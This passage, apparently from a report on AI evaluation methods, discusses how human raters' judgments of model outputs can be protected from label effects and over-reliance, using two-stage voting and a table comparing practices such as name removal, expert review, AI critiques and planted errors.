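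A laboratory can measure the effect of model names by having raters vote before and after seeing them. If 50 of 500 raters switch to model A when the names appear and 20 switch away from it, A gains 30 votes, or 6 percentage points. The laboratory should use the first vote to compare the models and the second only to measure the effect of the names. If raters are shown new evidence instead of names, the second vote is usually the better one. If the laboratory plans to reveal both evidence and names, it should show the evidence first, because knowing the names may change how raters read the evidence.

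Raters may change their answers only because they have had more time to think. To account for this, the laboratory can give a random half of them a second look with nothing new to read. Raters may also stick to their first answer to seem consistent, which would make the evidence or the name look less influential than it is.

Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's advice when they had to decide before seeing it. This support is indirect because the research concerned advice, not the names or sources behind an output. Neither GDPval nor Microsoft's report describes a second stage of this kind. It would add to the cost, but a laboratory could use it on a random sample of comparisons.

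### Practices compared

| Practice | What it hides or reveals | What it helps prevent | Remaining risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing model names | Hides the stated source | Label effects | Style can reveal the model | Good evidence that labels change ratings; Patwardhan and colleagues concede that their blinding was imperfect |
| Format masking | Hides differences in layout or length | Recognition and reactions to presentation | Raters no longer judge what users will see | Weak |
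| Experts with source files | Reveals the material behind the work | Missed errors that require knowledge or context | High cost, and no view of the model's actions | Good in translation; GDPval compared its experts only with an automated grader, not with people who lacked the expertise or the files |
| Search and code execution | Reveals outside facts or how a program behaves | Accepting claims or code on trust | Raters may lack time or not know what to check | Mixed: McAleese and colleagues found that reviewers who could run code still missed many bugs |
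| Rating separate qualities first | Directs attention to specific errors | Choosing on general impression alone | The final choice can still ignore errors | Moderate, from Hosking and colleagues |
| AI critiques | Reveal possible flaws | Overlooking errors | Invented flaws and shared mistakes | Good for finding flaws, as Saunders and colleagues report; mixed for accuracy |
| AI-selected evidence without a verdict | Reveals quotations but hides the AI's opinion | Over-reliance on the AI | The selection may be incomplete | Moderate at best: the gain that Jain and colleagues found vanished as raters improved |
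| Planted errors | Hides which outputs contain a known mistake | An unnoticed high false positive rate | Planted errors may differ from natural ones | Good as a measuring tool, as in the CriticGPT study |
| Two-stage rating | Hides evidence or names, then reveals them | Losing the original judgment | Extra cost, and raters may defend their first answer | Indirect |
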